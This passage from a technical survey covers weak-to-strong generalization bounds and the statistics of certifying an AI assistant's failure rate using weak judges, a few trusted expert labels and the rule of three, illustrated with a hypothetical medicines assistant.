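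Now suppose that slow-release tablets are less dangerous and the true scores are 0.9 and 0.5. The second reviewer's scores are then perfect, but the assistant trained on them still answers 0.7 and has an error of 0.04. The misfit is again 0.04, but this time all of it is error that the assistant introduced. The formula would give an impossible error of $-0.04$, because the truth is no longer in $V$.

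If $\varepsilon$ is the squared distance from the truth to the nearest function in $V$, the same proof gives

$$\|s-f\|^2\;\le\;\|g-f\|^2-M+2\sqrt{\varepsilon M}.$$

The bound guarantees an improvement only if the misfit is more than four times $\varepsilon$. In the first worked case, $\varepsilon=0.001$ raises the limit from 0.06 to 0.073, and $\varepsilon=0.01$ removes the gain. Charikar and colleagues also allow for a finite sample of $n$ weak labels, but this adds terms that shrink only as $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 labels, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1, which is as large as the reviewer's entire error, and it must still be multiplied by constants that the theorem doesn't specify.

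In their experiments, the gain closely followed the misfit on synthetic tasks and in predicting molecular properties, but the residual was sometimes large. On one molecular dataset, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was 0.90 for the best student, whose actual error was 1.07. On another, the figures were $-0.89$ and 1.39. Charikar and colleagues suggest training one student from each available supervisor and keeping the one with the lowest difference between the supervisor's error and the misfit. This picked the best student on two of the three molecular datasets, but calculating the difference requires knowing the supervisor's true error.

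### Other losses and weaker assumptions

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the same logarithmic loss that language models use. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the projection argument to every Bregman divergence. For a strictly convex function $\psi$, this is

$$D_\psi(p,q)=\psi(p)-\psi(q)-\nabla\psi(q)\cdot(p-q),$$

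the height of $\psi$ at $p$ above its tangent at $q$. Squared distance and KL divergence are both examples. With $f$, $g$ and $s$ now standing for probabilities, and again for a convex class that contains the truth, the result for cross-entropy is

$$\mathrm{CE}(f,s)\;\le\;\mathrm{CE}(f,g)-\mathrm{KL}(s\|g).$$

The student has to minimize $\mathrm{KL}(s\|g)$, whereas ordinary training minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(g\|s)$. Convexity is also harder to get, because the average of two logistic classifiers is generally not a logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of $k$ such classifiers on top of the student's representation, and prove that the extra error vanishes as $k$ grows. In their experiments, $k=100$ was enough for the gain to follow the misfit.

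Lower cross-entropy does not guarantee fewer wrong verdicts. Suppose a reviewer assigns a probability of 99 per cent to the correct verdict on 90 drafts and 1 per cent on the other 10. The reviewer's average cross-entropy is 0.47 nats. An assistant that assigns 80 per cent to the correct verdict on 85 drafts and 40 per cent on the other 15 has a lower average cross-entropy, 0.33 nats, but makes 15 mistakes instead of 10.

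Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of the misfit theorem for another KL-based loss, assuming that the student is confident enough. For ordinary classification they prove only a two-sided bound like the triangle inequality:

$$\big|\mathrm{KL}(f\|s)-\mathrm{KL}(f\|g)\big|\;\le\;C\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(g\|s)}$$

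for some positive constant $C$. Training makes the right-hand side smaller, so it also limits how far the student can improve on its supervisor. They prove a similar limit on the difference in calibration error, this time with explicit constants, but it is loose. A divergence of 0.01 nats between the two models still allows their calibration errors to differ by 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 2.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop both convexity and realizability. They average over many repetitions of the whole process, each with a newly trained supervisor and student. For squared loss, the student's average error is at most the supervisor's average error, minus the average misfit, plus

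$$2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s-f\|^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big\|s-\mathbb{E}[g\mid s]\big\|^2}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[g\mid s]$ is the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced this student. If the student matches that average, the residual is zero and the student has removed the random variation between supervisors. In a ridge regression example, Xu and colleagues prove that the residual vanishes as the student grows while the misfit stays positive, which guarantees a gain. Mistakes that every supervisor makes remain after averaging, so a bigger student does not remove them. The theorem also covers only the average over training runs, but a developer needs a bound for the one model they deploy.

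### Correcting mistakes through neighbouring inputs

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) base their analysis on the inputs rather than on the geometry of the student's class. They explain how a student can be right on some inputs that the supervisor labelled wrongly (pseudolabel correction) and do well on inputs that the supervisor did not label (coverage expansion).

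Suppose the reviewer recognizes a dangerous interaction when a draft uses the drugs' generic names but misses it when the draft uses brand names. Each misgraded draft then has a correctly graded neighbour, the same draft with generic names. An assistant that treats the two kinds of name alike gives both drafts the same grade, so if it copies the reviewer's mistake on the brand-name draft, it must disagree with the reviewer's correct grade on the generic-name draft.

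The expansion condition makes this precise. Let $\mathcal{N}(U)$ be the set of all neighbours of the inputs in $U$, where neighbours could be paraphrases or inputs with similar internal representations. A distribution satisfies $(c,q)$-expansion on two sets $A$ and $B$ if, for every subset $U$ of $B$ with $\Pr(U\mid B)>q$,

$$\Pr(\mathcal{N}(U)\mid A)\;>\;c\,\Pr(U\mid B).$$

For pseudolabel correction, $B$ contains the correctly graded drafts with a given true label, and $A$ contains the misgraded drafts with the same true label. The condition requires any large group of correctly graded drafts to have neighbours among a good share of the misgraded ones.

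In the simplest case, the assistant chooses between two grades and always gives neighbouring drafts the same one. Let $e_w$ be the reviewer's error rate, $d$ the rate at which the assistant disagrees with the reviewer's grades, and $a$ the share of correctly graded drafts that the assistant gets wrong.

1. The assistant is right on a share $1-a$ of the correctly graded drafts. By expansion, their neighbours make up at least $c(1-a)$ of the misgraded ones.
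2. The assistant gives those neighbours the same verdict, which is also right for them. It therefore corrects the reviewer on at least $c\,e_w(1-a)$ of all drafts.
3. Each correction reduces the triangle inequality's upper limit by two, so
$$R(h)\;\le\;e_w+d-2c\,e_w(1-a),\qquad a\le\frac{d-c\,e_w}{1-e_w-c\,e_w}.$$

Suppose the reviewer misgrades 20 per cent of drafts and the assistant disagrees with 15 per cent of the reviewer's grades, and that these rates are the same for safe and dangerous drafts.

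| Expansion factor $c$ | Limit on the assistant's error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
| 0.2 | 28.2% |
| 0.4 | 20.6% |
| 0.6 | 12.1% |

The limit falls below the reviewer's own error rate once $c$ exceeds about 0.41. Lang and colleagues prove a general theorem that also covers students that treat some neighbours differently. It raises the limit by $2e_w/(1-2e_w)$ times the share of inputs where this happens, or 2 points if 3 per cent of drafts are affected. A further version requires only that the student usually gives neighbours the same label.

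The theorem for coverage expansion uses the same idea, with the unlabelled inputs in place of the misgraded ones. In Lang and colleagues' example, one rule labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive, another labels reviews containing "horrible" as negative, and all other reviews are left unlabelled. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by looking for the same two words, but it learns nothing about the other reviews. A student built on a pretrained language representation corrects some of the rules' mistakes and does reasonably well on the other reviews. A bound that ignores the student's representation gives both students the same guarantee. If the rules cover half of the reviews with 20 per cent error, an earlier bound by Fu and colleagues allows the student an error rate as high as 82 per cent.

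If the reviewer misses the interaction no matter how the draft is worded, every paraphrase of a misgraded draft gets the same wrong grade. The misgraded drafts then have no correctly graded neighbours, so $c$ is zero and the bound is no better than the triangle inequality.

### Exact results for simple models

In some simple models, theorists can calculate how large the gain is and when it disappears. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons and is as accurate as that number allows. The student is infinitely wide and learns from the supervisor's predictions, a set-up that Medvedev and colleagues introduced in 2025.

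The student learns some patterns much faster than others. If the truth consists of fast patterns and the supervisor's errors are spread over many slow ones, stopping training early keeps most of the truth and leaves out most of the errors. On a scale where predicting zero everywhere has a squared error of 1, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's. It can reach that bound, up to a constant factor, if the truth has a single level of complexity and training stops at the right time. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could then train a student with an error of roughly 0.01. These results assume that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, an assumption that simulations support.

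The gain disappears in two situations:

- The supervisor has too few neurons. To learn a pattern of complexity $k$ in $d$ dimensions, it needs more than about $d^k$ of them. With fewer, its error stays of order 1 and squaring it does not help.
- Training goes on for too long, and the student ends up copying the supervisor exactly.

If the truth mixes several levels of complexity, each may need a different stopping time, and the improvement can then be smaller than quadratic. The best stopping time depends on the complexity of the truth and on the supervisor's error. Oliveira and Paquette can calculate it in their model, but a developer would not know it.

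*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that a student can improve on its supervisor without early stopping or any other advantage. Both models are linear, use the same training rule and fit their labels exactly. With $m$ weak labels, the student can learn only within an $m$-dimensional space, which may exclude more of the supervisor's noise than of the true signal. If $m$ is too small, the space leaves out too much of the signal, and if $m$ is too large, it includes too much of the noise. Depending on the noise and the distribution of the inputs, the student improves for every $m$ below the number of dimensions, for one range of $m$, or for two separate ranges. When the student has more random features than its supervisor, there is a second regime in which more labels help, but the student improves only above a certain width.

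Extra weak labels can make a student worse, which a developer might not expect because ordinary generalization bounds get tighter with more labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to large experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which language models also stopped outperforming their supervisors when they had too many weak labels. For another idealized model, *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) proves that plain fine-tuning on weak labels has fundamental limits, which refining the labels first can overcome.

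### An accurate supervisor can be the wrong choice

In the example with the tablets, the least accurate reviewer trained the best assistant. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show how general this is for squared loss and students whose predictions depend linearly on the weak labels. In one of their examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. The student does worse in the second world because it can represent the largest part of the supervisors' errors and so learns it.

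Let $q=g-s$ be the part of the supervisor's scores that the student does not absorb. If the student is a projection onto a linear space, as in the tablet example, the exact gain is

$$\|g-f\|^2-\|s-f\|^2\;=\;\|q\|^2-2\,\mathbb{E}[f q].$$

The first term is the misfit, and the second depends on whether what the student discarded was correct or mistaken. For the second reviewer, $q$ is 0.2 for ordinary tablets and $-0.2$ for slow-release ones. If the true score is 0.6 for both, $\mathbb{E}[fq]$ is zero and the gain is 0.04. If the true scores are 0.9 and 0.5, $\mathbb{E}[fq]$ is 0.04 and the gain is $0.04-0.08=-0.04$.

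$\mathbb{E}[fq]$ can't be determined from unlabelled data, however much there is. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same inputs, supervisors and students, and a misfit of 1 in both. Training on the first supervisor reduces the squared error by 3 in one world and increases it by 1 in the other. Any method without trusted labels must get the direction of the change wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. Comparing several supervisors doesn't solve the problem, because an error that they all share doesn't show up in their disagreements.

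### Testing the theorems as certificates

To use one of these theorems as a certificate, the developer needs a value or a bound for every quantity in it. The table shows which quantities the developer can obtain from weak labels and unlabelled inputs, and which depend on the ground truth.

| Result | Measurable without trusted labels | Depends on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | Misfit; convexity, from the student's design | Supervisor's error; distance $\varepsilon$ from the student's class to the truth |
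| Mulgund and Pabbaraju | KL misfit | Supervisor's cross-entropy; whether the class contains the truth |
| Yao and colleagues, two-sided bound | KL divergence between the models | Supervisor's error |
| Xu and colleagues | Average misfit, by repeating the training | Supervisor's average error; the student's own error, in the residual |
| Lang and colleagues | Disagreement with the weak labels; how often the student treats neighbours alike | Supervisor's error for each true label; expansion between correctly and wrongly labelled inputs |
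| Oliveira and Paquette | Widths and learning speeds of the networks | Complexity of the truth; supervisor's error; best stopping time |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi | Number of weak labels; distribution of the inputs | Strength of the true signal; noise in the supervisor's training labels |
| Li and Cai | Misfit | Correlation between the truth and what the student discarded |

We can always measure how much the student and supervisor disagree, but what that disagreement means always depends on the correct answers. Lang and colleagues show that expansion can in principle be checked on a finite sample, which isn't possible for most assumptions of this kind. But the check needs trusted labels, because it has to separate the inputs that were labelled correctly from those that weren't. Xu and colleagues' residual also contains the average of the supervisors that could have led to a given student,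 which they acknowledge nobody can generally compute.

A developer could use trusted labels to fill in the missing values. Suppose pharmacologists score 300 drafts, and the reviewer's squared error on them is 0.10. Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.071 at 95 per cent confidence. If the truth lies in the student's class, subtracting a misfit of 0.04 then limits the assistant's error to 0.131. But the developer could instead compare the assistant's scores with the same 300 labels, which requires no assumption about the student's class. If the theorem's assumptions do hold, the assistant's measured error should be about 0.06 or less, and adding 0.071 gives the same limit or a lower one.

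An advantage of measuring the reviewer is that the developer can reuse the result for every assistant later trained on that reviewer's scores, whereas a direct test needs a correction when the same labels help to choose between assistants. But the limit depends on $\varepsilon$, which may change whenever the student's representation does. A limit on squared error is also a weak limit on wrong verdicts. If the true score is 0 for safe drafts and 1 for dangerous ones, and the assistant withholds drafts that score above 0.5, each wrong verdict has a squared error of at least 0.25. A limit of 0.131 therefore allows the assistant to be wrong about as many as 52 per cent of drafts.

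## Restoring a guarantee with a few trusted labels

If pharmacologists check 300 of the assistant's answers and find none dangerous, the exact binomial formula gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on the assistant's failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence. A tighter bound would take more of the pharmacologists' time, but the reviewer can grade thousands of answers cheaply. The developer could use the pharmacologists' labels to estimate how often the reviewer is wrong, then correct the reviewer's count of dangerous answers in a much larger sample.

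### Correcting the reviewer's count

Let $R$ be the assistant's failure rate, here the share of the answers it sends that are dangerous, and let $R_J$ be the share that the reviewer flags as dangerous. The reviewer's true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of dangerous answers that the reviewer flags. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of safe answers that the reviewer flags by mistake. Every flagged answer is either dangerous or safe, so

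$$R_J = \text{TPR}\cdot R+\text{FPR}\,(1-R) = \text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,R.$$

As long as TPR is greater than FPR, we can solve for the true failure rate:

$$R=\frac{R_J-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

Suppose the reviewer has a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 2 per cent, and 20 of 1,000 answers are dangerous. The reviewer flags 18 of those and about 19.6 of the 980 safe ones, or 3.76 per cent of all answers. The formula then gives $(0.0376-0.02)/0.88$, which is 2 per cent, the true share of dangerous answers.

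Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The formula for random label flips, $(d-\rho)/(1-2\rho)$, is a special case, but the general version doesn't require the mistakes to be random. If the reviewer always overlooks one drug interaction, the TPR is lower by the share of dangerous answers that involve it. The two rates therefore apply only to this reviewer grading this assistant. The same reviewer would have a lower TPR on a new assistant that recommends the overlooked combination more often.

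### The "Noisy but Valid" test

The developer has to estimate both rates. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for the uncertainty in those estimates. It certifies a model only if the evidence rules out a failure rate at or above a tolerance $\alpha$. The paper's simulations use a tolerance of 25 per cent, with 100 trusted labels and 10,000 judged answers. The following hypothetical example applies the test with a less careful reviewer than the one above.

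1. Calibrate. Pharmacologists check 100 random answers and find 20 dangerous. The reviewer flagged 18 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 safe ones, so the estimated TPR is 90 per cent and the estimated FPR is 10 per cent.
2. Convert the tolerance. If the assistant failed exactly 25 per cent of the time, the reviewer would flag $\alpha'=0.1+0.8\times0.25$, or 30 per cent of its answers.
3. Subtract a margin for sampling error. With $n_J$ judged answers, and $n_1$ dangerous and $n_0$ safe answers in the calibration set, the threshold at 95 per cent confidence is
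$$c=\alpha'-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J}+\alpha^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}.$$
The margin is 5 points here, so $c$ is 25 per cent.
4. Count the flags. The reviewer grades 10,000 other answers and flags 24 per cent of them. That is below the threshold, so the assistant passes.

A direct test on the pharmacologists' labels alone would have allowed at most 17 dangerous answers in 100, so the assistant would have failed it.

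Feng and colleagues' theorem is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee they describe. It bounds the chance of certifying an unsafe model by 5 per cent plus a term of order $n_J^{-1/2}+n_1^{-1/2}+n_0^{-1/2}$, but doesn't give the constants. With 20 dangerous answers in the calibration set, $n_1^{-1/2}$ is already 0.22. If the reviewer makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the last two terms under the square root vanish, as though the developer knew both rates exactly. Langford found the same fault in the two-standard-deviation error bar. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare, and suggest exact binomial limits instead.

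One of their examples shows how a small calibration set can mislead. A classifier of offensive tweets had a true error rate of 41 per cent, above the tolerance of 30 per cent. In a calibration set of 25 tweets, the judge wrongly flagged 9 of the 17 that the classifier had got right, for an estimated FPR of 53 per cent. The judge flagged only 45 per cent of the large sample, so the test certified the classifier. The developer should have realised that the estimated FPR was too high, because the corrected failure rate would have been below zero.

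The wider experiments covered toxic comments, offensive tweets and answers from Alpaca-7B, with Llama models as judges. False certifications stayed near the intended 5 per cent. The test passed more safe models than direct testing did when the judge was good, but fewer when it was poor. With many judged answers, it does better than direct testing if and only if

$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2 > \frac{1}{R(1-R)}\left[\frac{\alpha^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{R}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{1-R}\right].$$

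When failures are rare, this roughly requires the FPR to be lower than the failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for estimates. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, the correction can reduce the variance only if that accuracy is above about 85 per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy, it helps for failure rates between 17 and 83 per cent, and at 99 per cent it still doesn't help for failure rates below about 1 per cent. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough for the correction to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

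### Prediction-powered inference

The correction uses the pharmacologists' labels only to measure the reviewer, and ignores the fact that 20 of the 100 answers were dangerous. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that information too. It starts from the failure rate in the trusted sample and adjusts it if the reviewer flagged a different share of answers there than in the large sample:

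$$\hat R = \hat R_{\text{trusted}}+\lambda\,\big(\hat R_J-\hat R_J'\big).$$

Here $\hat R_J$ is the flagged share in the large sample and $\hat R_J'$ is the flagged share in the trusted sample. The original method sets $\lambda=1$, and later versions choose the value that minimizes the variance. In the example, the reviewer flagged 26 per cent of the trusted sample and 24 per cent of the large one. The best $\lambda$ is about 0.66, which lowers the estimate from 20 per cent to 18.7 per cent. The table shows each method's upper limit on the failure rate for the same data, using normal approximations at 95 per cent confidence.

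| Method | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Pharmacologists' 100 labels alone | 27.3% |
| Corrected reviewer count | 23.8% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 23.2% |
| Corrected count, if the TPR and FPR were known exactly | 18.4% |

The last row shows the loss from having to estimate the reviewer's error rates. Feng and colleagues call this the oracle gap, and no practical method in their experiments closed it. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than their own test. They defend the test as a way to see why a reviewer is inadequate and to choose a better one. They could narrow the gap by assuming limits on the reviewer's error rates, especially with fewer than 50 trusted labels, but the test can become invalid if those limits are wrong.

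Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the two samples contain different shares of dangerous answers, whereas the correction needs only the TPR and FPR to be the same in both. The developer can therefore add dangerous answers to the calibration set to measure the TPR more precisely, as long as they are not selected for having been flagged by the reviewer, since that would inflate the TPR.

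In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use limits on the judge's error rates to estimate the failure rate. They find the failure rate, true positive rate and false positive rate that together make both samples most likely, while keeping the judge's two rates within ranges calculated from the trusted labels. On toxic comments and Alpaca-7B's answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods. A version that divides the answers into groups by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30 per cent.

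The method accepts some bias in return for less variance, which is risky for a safety claim. If the developer fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values, the bias remains however many answers the judge grades. An error in the FPR shifts the estimate $(1-R)/R$ times as much as an equal error in the TPR, or 999 times as much when one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. If the FPR is really 2 per cent but the developer fixes it at 2.1, the estimated failure rate will be about 0.11 percentage points too low even with many judged answers, which is enough to hide a true rate of 0.1 per cent completely. Shen and colleagues' theory also doesn't cover ranges calculated from the same labels as the estimate, so the method provides an estimate rather than a certificate.

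### A tolerance of one in a thousand

A tolerance of 25 per cent is far too loose for medical advice. Suppose the developer instead wants to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 0.1 per cent of answers are dangerous, and uses the first reviewer, whose TPR is 90 per cent and FPR is 2 per cent. In the easiest case, no answer is dangerous and the reviewer grades an unlimited number of them.

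1. The reviewer flags 2 per cent of the answers, all by mistake.
2. If 0.1 per cent of answers were dangerous, the reviewer would flag $0.02+0.88\times0.001$, or 2.088 per cent.
3. The developer has to distinguish these two percentages, so the margin for error in the FPR can be at most 0.088 points:
$$1.645\,(1-0.001)\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times0.98}{n_0}}\;\le\;0.00088.$$
4. Solving for $n_0$ gives about 68,000 trusted labels of safe answers.

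In a direct test, the pharmacologists would check $n$ random answers themselves. If they find no failures, the developer needs $0.999^n\le0.05$, which takes about 3,000 labels. A flawless assistant always passes this test. The corrected test needs about 23 times as many labels, and the assistant still has only a 50 per cent chance of passing, because the estimated FPR is as likely to be too low as too high. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 156,000 labels.

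The number of labels depends mainly on the FPR and the tolerance.

| Case | Corrected test, labels of safe answers | Direct test, no failures found |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 68,000 | 3,000 |
| TPR of 100% | 55,000 | 3,000 |
| FPR of 0.5% | 17,000 | 3,000 |
| FPR of 0.1% | 3,300 | 3,000 |
| Tolerance of 1% | 670 | 300 |

The pharmacologists could also check only flagged answers. If the reviewer catches at least 90 per cent of dangerous answers and flags 2 per cent of all answers, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean that at least 4.5 per cent of flagged answers are dangerous. If the pharmacologists checked 66 random flagged answers and found none dangerous, they could rule out a failure rate that high with 95 per cent confidence.

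But this saving depends entirely on the TPR. If the reviewer catches only 9 per cent of dangerous answers, the same 66 labels are consistent with a failure rate of 1 per cent. To establish a TPR of 90 per cent, the pharmacologists would need to find that the reviewer had flagged every one of at least 29 randomly chosen dangerous answers. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, finding 29 would mean checking about 29,000 random answers. The developer could write dangerous answers for the reviewer to grade, but those might be easier to spot than the assistant's own mistakes.

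### How much a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a better formula would not solve the problem. They consider a random sample with trusted labels and any number of judged answers, with two possible verdicts. No unbiased estimate of the failure rate can then have a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best $\lambda$. Its gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Each trusted label is worth at most

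$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},\qquad \rho^2=\frac{R(1-R)(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}{R_J(1-R_J)},$$

ordinary ones. For the reviewer with a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 2 per cent, and a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, $\rho^2$ is 0.038. The reviewer's grades therefore increase the value of each trusted label by only 4 per cent.

Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no better than the model it evaluates. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are good, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The judge can then at most double the value of each trusted label, however many answers it grades.

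An almost perfect judge shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose 1 per cent of the assistant's answers are dangerous, and the judge flags all of them along with an equal number of safe ones. The judge is then wrong about 1 per cent of answers, as often as the assistant fails. Only half of the flags are correct, so $\rho^2$ is just under one half. A judge that makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model, with $\varepsilon$ below 1, can multiply the value of trusted labels by at most $2/\varepsilon$. To reduce the number of trusted labels needed by 90 per cent, the judge could make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model.

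A judge that usually agrees with the truth does not necessarily reduce the number of trusted labels needed. When failures are rare, a judge that calls every answer safe is almost always right, but its verdicts carry no information. In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Dorner and colleagues found that judges could reduce the number of trusted labels needed by less than a factor of two, and often far less, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped, but the factor remained below two when Llama 3.1 judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

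The limit applies to random samples, so choosing which answers to label can beat it. But when Dorner and colleagues divided the answers into groups and sampled from each, adding a judge still rarely did more than double the value of the trusted labels for leading models. The limit also doesn't apply where checking an answer is so much easier than producing it that a weak supervisor makes fewer mistakes than the student.

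### Probably approximately correct labels

The developer could also correct the labels themselves instead of a count. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) combine a model's labels with expert ones so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels in a given dataset are wrong.

1. A model labels every draft and gives each label an uncertainty score.
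2. Experts label a random sample. For every possible cut-off $u$, the developer uses this sample to calculate an upper limit on the share of the dataset that would be wrong if the model's labels stood for all drafts with uncertainty up to $u$.
3. The developer raises the cut-off until that limit exceeds $\varepsilon$, then stops just short of it. Experts label all the remaining drafts.

Trying many cut-offs would normally require a union bound, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues left out when they chose a cut-off for weak labels. No union bound is needed here, because raising the cut-off can only add wrong labels to the total. Let $u^*$ be the first cut-off at which the true share of wrong labels exceeds $\varepsilon$. Because $u^*$ depends on the dataset and not on which drafts the experts happened to sample, the calculated limit at $u^*$ is valid with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the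 limit is valid, it also exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the developer stops before reaching $u^*$. The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are misleading, because bad scores only send more drafts to the experts.

On tasks with discrete labels, the method saved 14 to 60 per cent of the expert labels. The guarantee covers a fixed dataset, not a model trained on it, but we can use the triangle inequality to bound the model's error too. If at most 1 per cent of the labels in a held-out set are wrong and the assistant disagrees with 3 per cent of the labels, it is wrong on at most 4 per cent of that set, and a held-out bound extends this to new drafts. But this limit can never be lower than $\varepsilon$. To show that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the model's labels are wrong, experts must again check a random sample of about 3,000, even if they find no mistakes.

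### Where the trusted labels could come from

Each of these methods needs correct labels for a random sample of the cases the certificate covers, including those too hard for the weak supervisor. If the pharmacologists set aside 0.5 per cent of answers as too hard to judge, all of those answers could be dangerous, so the certified failure rate can be no lower than 0.5 per cent even if the rest are flawless. The answers they set aside are also likely to be the ones where the assistant's expertise exceeds theirs.

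When expert labels run short, developers may use a model to supply the rest. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example from its own tests of code quality. Human experts had scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated against those experts had labelled the other 39, so for most of the set, agreement with the "ground truth" was agreement with another model. The calibration set for the medicines assistant would have the same flaw if a model filled in the pharmacologists' missing grades, because any blind spot it shared with the reviewer would raise the measured TPR.

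Teams of experts with more time could judge harder cases. *EuroExec* (2026), which uses experts to evaluate language models on business decisions, notes, however, that another group of experts would give different scores and that the organization gradually loses access to the original group as new models appear. This is a serious problem for a certificate because the reviewer's error rates depend on the assistant and need measuring again whenever it changes.

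Real outcomes don't depend on an expert's opinion. Candès and colleagues, for example, treat experimentally measured protein structures as the correct labels for predicted ones. Hospital records might eventually show whether the assistant's advice harmed anyone, but only for advice that people followed, and only if someone connected the harm to the advice. The developer would also have to either release the assistant before certifying it or test it on old cases with known outcomes.

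An answer that is hard to judge can sometimes be broken into parts that are easier to check. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers judges that reach a verdict through explicit checks instead of just reading the answer. A judge for the medicines assistant could look up each dose and each pair of drugs in a database, which might lower its FPR enough to make the corrected test worthwhile. But an answer can pass every check and still be dangerous, for example because it overlooks the patient's kidney disease. To find out how often that happens, the developer needs someone who would notice the danger to examine a random sample of whole answers.

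## From average error to rare failures

A model with a very low error rate can still do harm often if enough people use it. If the medicines assistant answers a million questions a day and one answer in a million is dangerous, it gives dangerous advice about once a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same calculation for language models, which now answer billions of queries daily.

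An average error rate also gives every mistake the same weight, even though sending a dangerous draft could kill someone and withholding a safe one only takes up some of a user's time. A safety claim therefore needs a separate limit on the rate of severe failures, low enough for the number of times people will use the model. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because a model trained to minimize average loss can still produce highly undesirable outputs on a few rare inputs, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

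### The rule of three

If pharmacologists check $n$ independent answers and the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that they find no failures is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

$$e^{-pn}=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it for complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 paper by Eypasch and colleagues that recommends reporting such limits, because a risk can be real even if nobody has observed it.

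The table shows how many answers the pharmacologists would have to check. The last column assumes no failures, five minutes per answer and 2,000 working hours a year.

| Limit on the failure rate | Answers, no failures | Answers, one failure | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 250 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 125 working years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 125,000 working years |

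*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the same figure of three billion runs for ordinary software. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent multiplies these numbers by only 2.3, but lowering the limit on the failure rate a thousandfold requires a thousand times as many answers.

The assistant is likely to pass only if its true failure rate is far below the limit. At a third of the limit, it has a 37 per cent chance of getting through the test without a failure. At a tenth, the chance is 74 per cent.

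Passing a small test provides almost no evidence about very rare failures. An assistant that fails once in a million answers has a 99 per cent chance of giving 10,000 test answers without a failure, and one that never fails is certain to do so. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that, for any fixed way of scoring harm and any maximum number of trials, there is a harm rate below which finding no harm is not informative evidence of safety.

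The number of trials also has to be known. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examines AI developers' published evaluations, notes that a reported rate of 0 per cent may not mean zero failures if the developer omits the number of trials and the rounding rule. Repeated attempts at one task also cannot simply be counted as independent trials.

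### The extra cost of using training data

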